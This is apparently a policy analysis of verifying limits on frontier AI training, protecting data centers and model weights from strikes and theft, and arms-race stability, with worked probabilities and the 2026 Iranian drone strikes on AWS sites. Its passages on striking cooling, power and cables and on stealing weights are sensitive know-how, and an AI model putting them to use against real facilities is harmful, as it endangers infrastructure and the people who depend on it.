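If analysis takes a week and the response takes two, inspectors have to visit every five days. If they come at unpredictable times, so that the operator cannot pause the run before each visit, they need to average about one visit every 40 hours for a 95% chance of arriving within those five days. When the time from breach to capability is only four days, no schedule of visits works. The agreement then needs instruments that report continuously and penalties that governments have agreed in advance.

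Two weeks may be too little time to respond. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The case of an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk partly supports this. American satellites spotted it in 1983 and the US government accused Moscow within a year, but the Soviet government did not admit the breach until 1989. The delay did limited harm because a radar takes years to build and is vulnerable the whole time, whereas a training run would have finished in a month.

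Late detection is more harmful because weights can be copied. Daley writes that a system that detects a run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and escalating penalties, such as extra inspections and then loss of market access.

### Why reassuring access is also dangerous

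More frequent and more intrusive inspections would bring verification closer to adequate, but they would also reveal more to the inspecting side. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this conflict is the main reason states seldom agree to limit arms.

1. Arming is expensive, so an agreement that produced the same balance of power without it would leave both states better off.
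2. B will cheat if it expects to get away with it. A therefore needs at least a certain chance of detecting cheating.
3. If A's own satellites and spies give it that chance, the two can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, B has to open its facilities.
4. Opening them reveals more than whether B is complying. Inspectors may learn where B is weak, how to attack its bases or whom to recruit as spies.
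5. A cannot reliably promise to ignore what it learns. Beyond a certain level of openness, A would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement.
6. If the openness that A needs for reassurance exceeds the openness that B can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman derive the second step from a formal model. If the cost of arming is small enough to ignore, B will comply when:

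λ + τ(1 − λ) ≥ λ × (G ÷ S)

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, G is what B gains from the new arms compared with being caught and punished, and S is the most that A can offer B for complying. The left side is the chance that B loses its reward, either because A catches it or because the new arms become visible. If G is five times S and λ is 10%, A needs a 44% chance of detection. If λ rises to 15%, A needs 71%. Faster breakout therefore requires closer monitoring, which is more likely to exceed what B can allow.

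The model also implies that if monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would be possible however quickly B could arm and however slowly A could respond. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of B's cheating at once and respond no more slowly than it would have without an agreement, so the agreement would not worsen A's military position.

Nitze's standard is stricter, because the complying state must be able to undo the benefit of the other side's cheating. For an agreement like Daley's, in which both sides keep developing AI, Coe and Vaynman's comparison with having no agreement seems more sensible. Nitze's standard makes more sense for a ban on training, because a state that had dismantled its own clusters would respond more slowly than one that had never signed.

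Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, according to Coe and Vaynman, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because its government believed that the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other countries unconvinced that the programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships, which their spies could count without inspections.

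### Where AI data centers stand

The severity of the conflict depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 military technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

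| | Narrow uses | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles: states had many ways to verify limits | Warships and aircraft: states relied on intelligence or limited access |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, space systems: almost no agreements |

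AI data centers seem to belong in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is deeply embedded in the economy. The same chips can train a weapons model or a chatbot, and an operator can switch a cluster from one job to the other within hours. The large cloud companies rent computing power to banks, hospitals, laboratories and intelligence agencies, sometimes from the same buildings.

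AI's position on the first scale depends on what an agreement limits. If the rule covers any training run above a certain size, inspectors do not have to separate military from civilian work. A very large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, which makes it easier to distinguish from ordinary work, though not as easy as telling a battleship from a cargo ship. Such a rule would move AI toward the top-right corner, where states have reached agreements that needed only limited access.

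Coe and Vaynman draw a similar contrast in nuclear technology. A ban on producing plutonium or enriched uranium covers a few large plants that work slowly, while a ban on turning the material into bombs could require inspections at many military bases. Large training runs resemble producing the material. Running a finished model or adapting it for a weapon is more like bomb-making, because a few servers anywhere can do it.

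Governments could also reduce the number of secrets at inspected sites by having the largest models trained in dedicated buildings, away from customers' data and military work. This would be somewhat less efficient, since operators like to move chips between training models and serving customers as demand changes.

The same skeptical institute, the National Institute for Public Policy, rejects the whole approach in a second publication (2026). It argues that counting and capping weapons does not fit a general-purpose technology, because countries are really competing over chips, factories, energy and skilled people. This criticism applies well to any attempt to limit "AI" as such, but less well to a rule about very large training runs, which can be counted. Whether rivals would want such a rule is a separate question about their incentives to race.

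### Three inspections or seven

Even when both sides agree on what to inspect, they may disagree about how much inspection is enough. Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some events. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

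Suppose instruments recorded 100 suspicious events in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three inspections would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. Nothing in seismology shows that 53% is enough or 27% too little. Daley, who uses the dispute as his opening example, makes the same point. The choice between three and seven inspections was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and every inspection was also an opportunity to spy.

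Opponents of an agreement can take advantage of this. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the test ban stressed the assumptions that made this look easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity unnoticed. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, about how small an undeclared run inspectors must be able to find and how to count a run spread over many sites. Some objections will expose real flaws, and others will be attempts to defeat the agreement.

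In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. States that expected a rival to deceive them may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive inspections, while those that already had an informal understanding may prefer light monitoring.

#### How better analysis can make things worse

Daley's central claim is that technology can worsen the conflict, even when it lets inspectors learn more from less access. Software that is good at spotting a forbidden training run can extract other secrets from the same data equally well. Successive summary reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, hiring patterns and power consumption, such details could show how quickly a state could mobilize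 its compute in a crisis.

The inspected state also has to consider what future AI might find in the data it hands over. It therefore shares less, which leaves its rival more uncertain. The rival's politicians then demand more access, which increases the inspected state's fear of spying. Better AI analysis can thus shrink the range of agreements that both sides would accept.

Daley does not measure how strong this effect would be, and he accepts that better analysis recovers some ability to detect cheating. But the mechanism is the same as in Coe and Vaynman's model, where more information helps the monitoring side both check compliance and prepare for conflict.

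Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see would not meet this test. Daley calls it conjecture whether monitoring of frontier compute can achieve filterability against a state.

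### Designs that reveal only the answer

Researchers who favor verification think that cryptography can do much to separate what inspectors need to confirm from what should stay secret. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes how one party can prove that it ran an agreed program on the right private data while revealing only the result. Harack and coauthors propose a jointly checked data center that would work this way. Amodo proposes that the parties define in advance a short list of claims that outsiders can test, and that they withhold everything else.

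In Coe and Vaynman's terms, these designs let B safely allow more checking. If they worked perfectly, they would remove the conflict between transparency and security for the work they cover. Re-running a sample of a declared training run and releasing only a verdict comes close to this, as long as no secrets leak from the trusted data center.

A short breakout time calls for frequent reports, but a daily figure for chip use would show a rival how a laboratory's workload changes from day to day. A device could instead send a daily message, such as "no undeclared run above the limit", which reveals almost nothing else as long as it stays the same. A missing message would still leak a little information, because it might mean a power cut or a failed machine.

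Cryptography helps least with undeclared sites. To find out whether a building on a military base contains chips, inspectors have to look inside or trust another country's intelligence. Looking inside carries the greatest security risk of any inspection, and calculations on declared data can't replace it. Filtering official reports also doesn't limit what a country learns separately from spies and satellites.

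Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but that work did not test a whole system against a state. He proposes that laboratories, chip makers and security experts test what each system can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning, before governments commit to negotiating positions. A group of seismologists did something similar for the nuclear test ban over two decades, but AI would need much shorter cycles.

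### The US–Chinese experts' proposal

The best-known recent proposal by American and Chinese experts would require less than this. *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings in September 2026, sets out recommendations by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed banning AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons, agreeing on a definition of "meaningful human control", and setting up a military hotline for AI incidents.

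The rules on human control do badly on the tests of adequacy. One violation could be disastrous, so inspectors would have to prevent every violation. A country might notice a cyberattack within minutes and still not know whether a person had ordered it. To check in advance, inspectors would need access to the software of military command systems, which neither government would allow. Neither side could therefore verify these rules, though the rules can still state what each side regards as unacceptable.

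The hotline avoids the problem because a government can use it without opening any facility. But it only works if the other side answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the existing US–Chinese crisis line because Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023.

The two governments have adopted a version of the least demanding idea. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement, and classifies it as a voluntary confidence-building measure.

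More demanding agreements are still at the research stage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose twelve authors include scholars from both countries, discusses verification through oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure. It finds that the methods vary in maturity and calls for research on verification that both countries could trust.

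## Survivability: what is left after an attack

Verification can show a government that a rival is breaking an agreement, but it does not protect the government's own chips and models. If the rival attacks them, the government can use only what still works. Survivability is the ability of an asset, or of the capability it supports, to remain usable after an attack.

The idea of survivability comes from nuclear strategy. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 policy brief by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, defines it as an arsenal's ability to withstand an enemy's first strike and retaliate. A large arsenal is not necessarily survivable. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out that one outdated atomic bomb might destroy a great many jets and missiles on the ground. He considered a country with ten bombers, each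 in its own strong shelter, facing an enemy with thousands of missiles, and put a bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million. Forces this vulnerable can also make both sides "trigger happy", as RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* put it.

Military planners can harden their forces with concrete and steel, hide them, keep them moving, or disperse them so that one weapon cannot destroy many. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* argues that these four methods deserve more emphasis than the bombers and missiles they protect. A missile submarine both hides and moves. According to The Defense Post (2024), the Polaris submarine missiles and Minuteman land-based missiles that the United States deployed from 1960 soon made Wohlstetter's fears outdated.

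Like a missile submarine, a drive holding model weights is hard for an attacker to find, because it could be in a vault anywhere and gives off no heat there. A large data center is easier to find because it stays in one place and satellites can see its cooling equipment.

Wohlstetter listed six requirements for a bomber force, and surviving an attack was only one of them. The force also had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, and after an attack its crews had to receive an order, reach enemy territory, get past the air defenses and destroy their targets. Similarly, chips that survive an attack are useless without electricity, cooling, a network connection and people who know how to run them.

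### The file, the computing power and exclusive control

The owner of a frontier model needs to protect the weights file, the ability to run the model at scale, and exclusive control, meaning that nobody else has a usable copy. An attack can take away any one of these and leave the other two.

| What the owner loses | How it might happen | What the owner still has | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
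| The weights file | Malicious software deletes every copy, including the backups | Working chips, and a model that nobody else has either | Months of training |
| The ability to run the model at scale | Missiles destroy the clusters or their power supply | A secret copy in a vault | Months to years |
| Exclusive control | A thief copies the file | The file and the chips | Never |

An owner who loses the model weights can fall back on an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier. If the owner loses the clusters but keeps the weights, they could still run the model on a dozen or two chips, but only on a small scale.

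Nuclear planners can accept heavy losses because a single surviving warhead can destroy a city. Computing power, by contrast, falls roughly in proportion to the number of chips lost. If an attack left a developer with 70,000 of its 700,000 H100s, a training run of 10^26 operations would take six weeks instead of four days, and longer if the surviving chips were in different places.

### More copies, more targets for thieves

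Suppose that a developer keeps a copy of its weights at each of its data centers, that all the sites are the same size, and that an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one. Suppose also that, separately from any such attack, each site has a 2% chance of a breach in which a thief copies the weights. If the outcomes at different sites are independent, then with *n* sites:

chance of losing every copy = 0.9^n

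chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.98^n

| | 10 sites | 50 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing every copy | 35% | 0.5% |
| Expected share of chips that survive | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a thief gets the weights | 18% | 64% |

Going from ten sites to fifty makes the file almost certain to survive, because one copy is enough to restore the rest. It does not change the expected amount of computing power that survives, because each chip still has a 10% chance of surviving at any site. It also makes theft more likely than not, because a thief needs to succeed at only one site.

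The 90% risk assumes that the attacker has enough weapons for every site. If an attacker had only nine missiles, each certain to destroy one site, a country with ten sites would keep one, while a country with 50 would keep 41, or 82% of its chips. Dispersal therefore protects computing power mainly against attackers with too few weapons to hit every site.

#### When failures are not independent

Sites often share weaknesses, such as the same software, electricity grid or administrators. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an attacker finds a way to destroy all the sites at once, and that otherwise each site has an independent 87.5% chance of being destroyed, which keeps the overall risk to each site at 90%. The chance of losing every copy is then 41% with ten sites and 20% with fifty, and adding more sites cannot bring it below 20%. A few copies on unplugged drives, in different countries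 and under different administrators, would reduce this chance more than another fifty on the same network.

Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect on the theft calculation. If the only way into any site were a flaw shared by all of them, and a thief had a 2% chance of finding it, the chance of theft would be 2% whether there were ten copies or fifty. This doesn't justify making the sites identical, because thieves would work much harder to find such a flaw, probably raising the chance above 2%.

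#### Splitting the key

Encryption can reduce this tradeoff for backups. The owner can encrypt the file and divide the key into fifty pieces, one for each site, so that any two pieces unlock the file and one piece alone reveals nothing. A thief then has to breach two sites, which lowers the chance of theft from 64% to 26%, but the owner needs two sites to survive, which raises the chance of losing the model from 0.5% to 3.4%. If unlocking the file takes three pieces, the chance of theft falls to 8% and the chance of loss rises to 11%.

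Splitting the key does little to protect copies in use, because chips have to decrypt the weights to run them. A service that answers customers from fifty sites needs fifty working copies, and a thief could try to steal any of them.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE. A strike near a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, damaged it. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented military operation to deliberately target commercial data centers of this kind. The United States and Israel also attacked data centers in Tehran linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war* (2026).

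The AWS sites were public cloud facilities that rented computing to banks, businesses and government agencies, not frontier training clusters. The strikes are therefore direct evidence about how fragile data center buildings are, but only indirect evidence about how an attack would affect an AI developer.

Iran's reasons for striking the data centers are uncertain. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the US military made them targets by running AI on AWS infrastructure during its campaign against Iran. UNIDIR found no public information on whether these particular sites supported military operations. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they did, and suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors and disrupt daily life.

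#### How the damage spread

The explosions caused only part of the harm. AWS reported structural damage, power interruptions, and water damage from putting out fires, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Verdict's *AWS suffers cloud service disruption after fire at UAE data facility* adds that firefighters disconnected one site from both the grid and its backup generators while they worked. Backup generators cannot keep a data center running when it is unsafe to have electricity in the building.

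Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech account, gives details from an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. At a Dubai site that took a direct hit, 14 server racks were out of operation and the damage affected five more. Water got into the building, and the cooling failed. Nineteen racks is a small number for a commercial data center, but without power or cooling an operator has to shut down the undamaged racks too.

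AWS divides each of its data center regions into physically separate "availability zones" (AZs), so that a fire in one does not stop the others. Centrum.cz notes that the zones in a region are typically within about 100 km of each other. That separation protects against a local accident but not a military campaign. In Bahrain, the March strike disrupted one zone, and further damage in April disrupted a second and took the whole region offline. AWS said this "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

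#### What AWS and its customers lost

On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not recover any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still trying to restore the other two UAE zones. It planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Customers with copies elsewhere did far better. Several banks and payment companies had outages, but *The world’s internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) reports that Careem, a taxi and delivery company, fully restored its services within 48 hours. Centrum.cz says it moved its systems to another region overnight. After the first strike in Bahrain, AWS advised customers there to leave, and most did before the region failed in April. Only customers who had nothing outside the damaged zones and did not move in time lost data permanently.

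An AI developer could save its weights in the same way. If it copied a snapshot of a training run to another continent every few hours, it would lose only a few hours of progress in a strike. But resuming the run would be much harder than restoring a taxi service. Verdict reports that AWS has 123 groups of data centers in 39 regions, so plenty of other ordinary servers could take over. Resuming a run on 100,000 H100s would require another cluster of about that size, and the few that exist are already in use.

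The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* argues that cloud companies, by spending tens of billions of dollars on backup capacity, have built something that behaves like "a survivable military network". That fairly describes how ordinary cloud services coped, at least for customers who used more than one region. It is much less true of frontier training, which depends on a small number of very large sites.

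An emergency move also puts exclusive control of the weights at risk. A developer that rushes its weights to a borrowed data center has to trust that site's staff and machines, with little time to check either. Someone could also recover drives from the ruins of the original data center. Encrypting those drives greatly reduces that risk, provided the keys were not in the same building.

### Underground buildings and air defenses

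The UAE is reconsidering how to build its largest AI project, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi led by G42. People familiar with the discussions describe replacing most of the original campus with a network of sites across the country, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials are also considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, and extra power and cooling. They have not announced a final plan, and G42 says work is progressing as planned.

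Concrete would probably limit the damage from drones like those that hit AWS, but it would offer less protection against a major power. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today, because missiles have become much more accurate.

Heat is a bigger problem for an underground data center than for a silo. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a one-gigawatt site has to remove about a gigawatt of heat continuously. An owner can put the chips under a mountain, but the cooling system still has to release the heat into the air or water outside. An attacker who cannot reach the chips can destroy the cooling towers, pumps or power lines instead. The chips would survive, but the owner could not use them until repairs were finished.

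A small underground cluster is more practical. A bunker with 1,000 H100s would need about 1.6 megawatts, which ordinary generators can supply, and could run 76 copies of a one-terabyte model at once. It could preserve a state's most important uses of AI through a war, though not its AI industry. Emirati officials are considering putting the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains.

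Air defenses have to work nearly every time. If interceptors stop 90% of incoming drones and an attacker sends 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. One hit may be enough to shut down a building, as the strikes on AWS showed. Interceptors can also run out, and RUSI lists depleting the Gulf states' stockpiles among Iran's aims.

Dispersal also makes air defense harder. A government can surround one campus with interceptors, but if it splits the campus into fifty sites, it needs fifty sets or has to leave some sites undefended. Building near a military base avoids this problem because the base already has defenses, but it also puts the data center next to an obvious target. The first part of the UAE campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a purported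 map of the site.

### Dispersal and training across many sites

Wohlstetter thought some dispersal was essential, but he warned that adding bases could cost the defender more than destroying them would cost the attacker. The defender has to build, staff and maintain each additional base, while the attacker needs only one more weapon to destroy it. Data centers have the same problem. If a developer divided a $35 billion site equally among fifty locations, each would still contain about $700 million of equipment, far more than a drone or cruise missile costs.

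Inference is the easiest work to disperse. Each site can run its own copies of a model and answer its own users, so losing one site does not stop the others. Training is harder to spread out because the sites have to keep combining their updates to the weights.

For a trillion-weight model, one set of corrections is about a terabyte. If each training step took ten seconds and the sites combined their corrections after every step, they would need links of 800 gigabits per second to finish each exchange within ten seconds. If each site instead worked alone for 100 steps between exchanges, it would exchange data about every 17 minutes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second link could finish the exchange in 13 minutes. Training would be somewhat less efficient, because each site would spend those 100 steps improving its own version of the model without the others' corrections.

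Training spread across many sites could survive the loss of several of them if the software let the rest continue with fewer chips. But every site would need all or much of the weights, which brings back the risk of theft. The constant traffic between sites would also conflict with the limits on outgoing data that the strictest security plans require.

The links between sites are also targets. Iran's armed forces have drawn up plans to attack undersea cables in the Gulf if the United States and Israel resume their strikes, according to a Reuters report cited in EnterpriseAM's *Masdar buys one of Greece's largest solar projects*. If an attacker cut the cables, sites in different countries could still run finished models separately but could not train one together.

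Dispersal is valuable to a country that expects drone attacks by a weaker enemy, because the enemy may not have enough drones to hit every site. Against a major power, it mainly delays the damage, and a developer may reasonably decide that a few large, efficient sites and a well-protected backup of the weights are a better investment.

### Spare chips

An owner can also plan to recover quickly instead of trying to prevent the damage. Buying 70,000 H100s to keep in storage, equal to a tenth of New Carlisle's computing power, would have cost about $2.4 billion at the chip's release price. The stored chips would earn nothing in peacetime and matter less every year. Chips retired from frontier training would be a cheaper reserve. Either way, the owner would need an empty building with power and cooling, which can take longer to provide than the chips.

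A national government has a better option, because its companies already own a large reserve of working chips. After an attack, the American government could ask cloud companies to move a frontier model onto chips previously used to rank advertisements. The plan would need contracts and compatible software in advance, and it would put secret weights on machines not secured for them. But it makes depriving the United States of AI much harder than depriving any single American developer of it.

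Smaller countries have less computing power to turn to after an attack. If most of a country's AI computing power is on one campus and that campus is attacked, the country's companies would have to rent chips abroad, as AWS's customers did with ordinary servers.

### Power supplies and chip factories

An attacker can stop a data center by hitting the substation or power lines that serve it. Utilities often wait years for large transformers, which manufacturers build to order. A site with its own power plant depends less on the grid, but the plant is another target and may need a steady supply of gas.

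War also slows repairs. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that major AI projects in the Gulf, worth more than $100 billion, have generally continued without broad stoppages despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. Some have fallen behind schedule, partly because of a worldwide equipment shortage and partly because of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. AWS was repairing its sites under the same conditions, and new attacks came before it had finished repairing earlier damage.

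Chip factories determine whether anyone can replace lost chips. If an attack destroyed TSMC's factories in Taiwan but no data centers, nobody would lose any computing power that day. If 5% of chips failed each year, 86% of the existing stock would still work after three years. But any chips lost after the attack, whether to wear or to another attack, would be nearly impossible to replace until someone rebuilt the factories.

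A war over Taiwan could therefore freeze the world's stock of advanced chips at roughly its current size. The United States would start with most of them. China would start with far fewer, but Huawei's separate manufacturing chain would still be producing new ones. How well each side's computing power survived would depend on how long the war lasted as well as how many data centers it destroyed.

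A country that imports its chips may also need the supplier's permission to replace them. Under a rule published in July, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can buy advanced American chips without a license until April 6, 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test* (2026). If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a license, and the rule does not explain what becoming an American company involves. If Iran destroyed G42's chips soon after that deadline, the speed of its recovery could depend as much on American licensing decisions as on its engineers.

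## Arms-race stability: whether limits reduce the incentive to race

A country can protect its computing power by owning more chips than an attacker could destroy. But a rival may see the extra chips as an attempt to get ahead, so it may buy more of its own, and then neither country is safer than before.

Strategists call the absence of such pressures "stability." The economist Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), recalls that the term came from physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers after a disturbance. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, in reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and in limiting the violence if war comes. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) calls Schelling and Halperin's definition of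 arms control the most widely used.

Strategic stability now usually means that neither side gains by acting first when conflict seems likely (crisis stability), or by building up faster or cheating on limits (arms-race stability). Early writers mostly meant crisis stability. According to *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), Washington and Moscow still tied the term closely to the danger of a first strike when they first agreed on it in a 1990 joint statement.

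Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, prefers a narrower definition of arms-race stability. He would count a build-up as a sign of instability only if a state adds weapons because it fears that an opponent could gain by using nuclear weapons first. The broader definition fits AI better because Acton's would exclude most AI competition, in which countries and companies build to get ahead as well as to protect what they have.

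### The case for limits

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race with a formula for a state's security:

security = own AI capability − ψ × rival's AI capability

Here ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. A state that slows down alone to make its AI safer loses security if its rival keeps going. Both states therefore keep racing and spend as little on safety as they can.

If ψ is 1, equal advances by both sides cancel out, so the formula does not show that slowing down together would be better. Any benefit from restraint has to come from avoiding dangers that the formula leaves out, such as losing control of an AI system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that these dangers are substantial even for the winner. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) therefore treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too.

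The difference matters for what verification has to achieve. The numbers below are illustrative scores for one side.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | +1 | −1 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −2 | −3 |
| It holds back and its rival races | −3 | −4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Inspections can change this if getting caught cheating leads to an open race. A state then gains 1 point by cheating undetected and loses 2 if it is caught, so it does worse by cheating once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. In the trust dilemma, neither state wants to race alone. Each will hold back if it is more than 50% sure that its rival is doing the same, so good information about the rival is enough for restraint, without any threat of punishment.

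Verified limits on compute can reduce the incentive to race only if each side is building mainly because it fears the other's lead, both can see whether the limits hold, and warning of a violation comes early enough that neither needs extra capacity as insurance.

### What drives the build-up

Fear of a foreign rival explains only part of the build-up. Private companies own most of the world's AI compute, and they use much of it to serve customers and rank advertisements. They also race each other. Miles Brundage, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

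The nuclear record also gives reason to doubt that limits reduce the incentive to race. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's ideas, cites a study of the US–Soviet competition that drew on classified documents and largely ruled out arms racing as an explanation for each side's decisions. Many scholars think arms races mostly reflect political disputes. If so, a limit on chips would leave the main cause of the rivalry in place.

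But a treaty could slow the commercial race even if it did little for the political one. A company may want to slow down but fear losing customers to a competitor. It could slow down safely if its government held every company to the same limit, and governments can enforce rules far more easily at home than abroad.

### Visible limits and early warning

Outsiders can see large clusters much more easily than progress in AI. Brundage thinks that compute can support a verification system because advanced chip factories are so expensive that they are hard to hide. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, stresses how much outsiders still cannot see. Developers make progress through data and private code, so states cannot easily judge how far ahead a rival is, and they tend to assume the worst.

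Under a verified limit, neither side would have to assume one of the worst cases, that its rival is secretly training a much larger model. But the limit would not show how good the rival's methods are.

Warning time also shrinks if an agreement limits training runs but lets the number of chips grow. 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take 29 days to complete a prohibited training run of 10^26 operations. If the stock available for cheating grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's compute has, the same run would take about nine days after one year and under three days after two.

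*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this problem in a formal model of a pause. Both countries keep to the pause as long as each one's benefit from it at least equals the cost of the monitoring needed to deter cheating. As compute grows, a secret program can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, so monitoring has to become faster and more expensive. In Gan's example, cooperation is sustainable through month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the assumptions, but the model gives a good reason to limit chip stocks as well as training runs, or to review the agreement every year or so.

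States under a limit would have some insurance, because their companies would keep clusters for serving customers and their engineers would still know how to train large models. That makes a limit easier to accept, since nobody has to dismantle an industry, but it also keeps breakout times short.

### Whether AI can be capped at all

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the National Institute for Public Policy's case that governments cannot count and cap a general-purpose technology as they would a class of weapons. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with no change in anyone's inventory.

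A limit on the largest training runs avoids this problem because it applies whatever the model is for. Dodge and Hochberg also want strict export controls on chips and on rented computing power, including chips already sold. To enforce these controls, American officials would have to know where the chips are and who is using them, which is much of what a verified limit requires. The main difference is that export controls do not require China's consent.

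Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, accept that limits on AI itself will fail and instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would make military AI systems recognizable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware or safety protocols. Companies would join to gain government contracts and keep access to markets. This might reduce suspicion about drones or ships, but it would not slow the competition to train the most capable general model.

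### Why a leader might accept limits

A country that expects to stay ahead has little obvious reason to stop racing. Dodge and Hochberg say China favors AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat, so limits would slow the United States while China caught up. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) expects both countries to refuse limits on the race to superintelligence because neither would want to stop while other states and private companies kept pursuing it. Ferguson invests in AI companies, but his argument does not depend on that.

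China, as the follower, would also have reason to object to a freeze. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute, and freezing both stocks would make that ratio permanent. Acton notes that many Chinese writers treat balance and symmetry as part of strategic stability and doubt that the concept applies between unequal powers. Equal stocks would satisfy that concern, but the United States would have to give up six-sevenths of its chips to match China's stock.

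A limit on the size of each training run avoids some of this. Huawei's data center at Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks, so a limit at that level would bind China as well as the United States. Neither side would have to scrap chips. The United States could not train a much larger model, but it could still run about seven times as many model copies as China.

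In Gan's model, the leader has another reason to consider a pause. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and slows down, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, this effect could be large.

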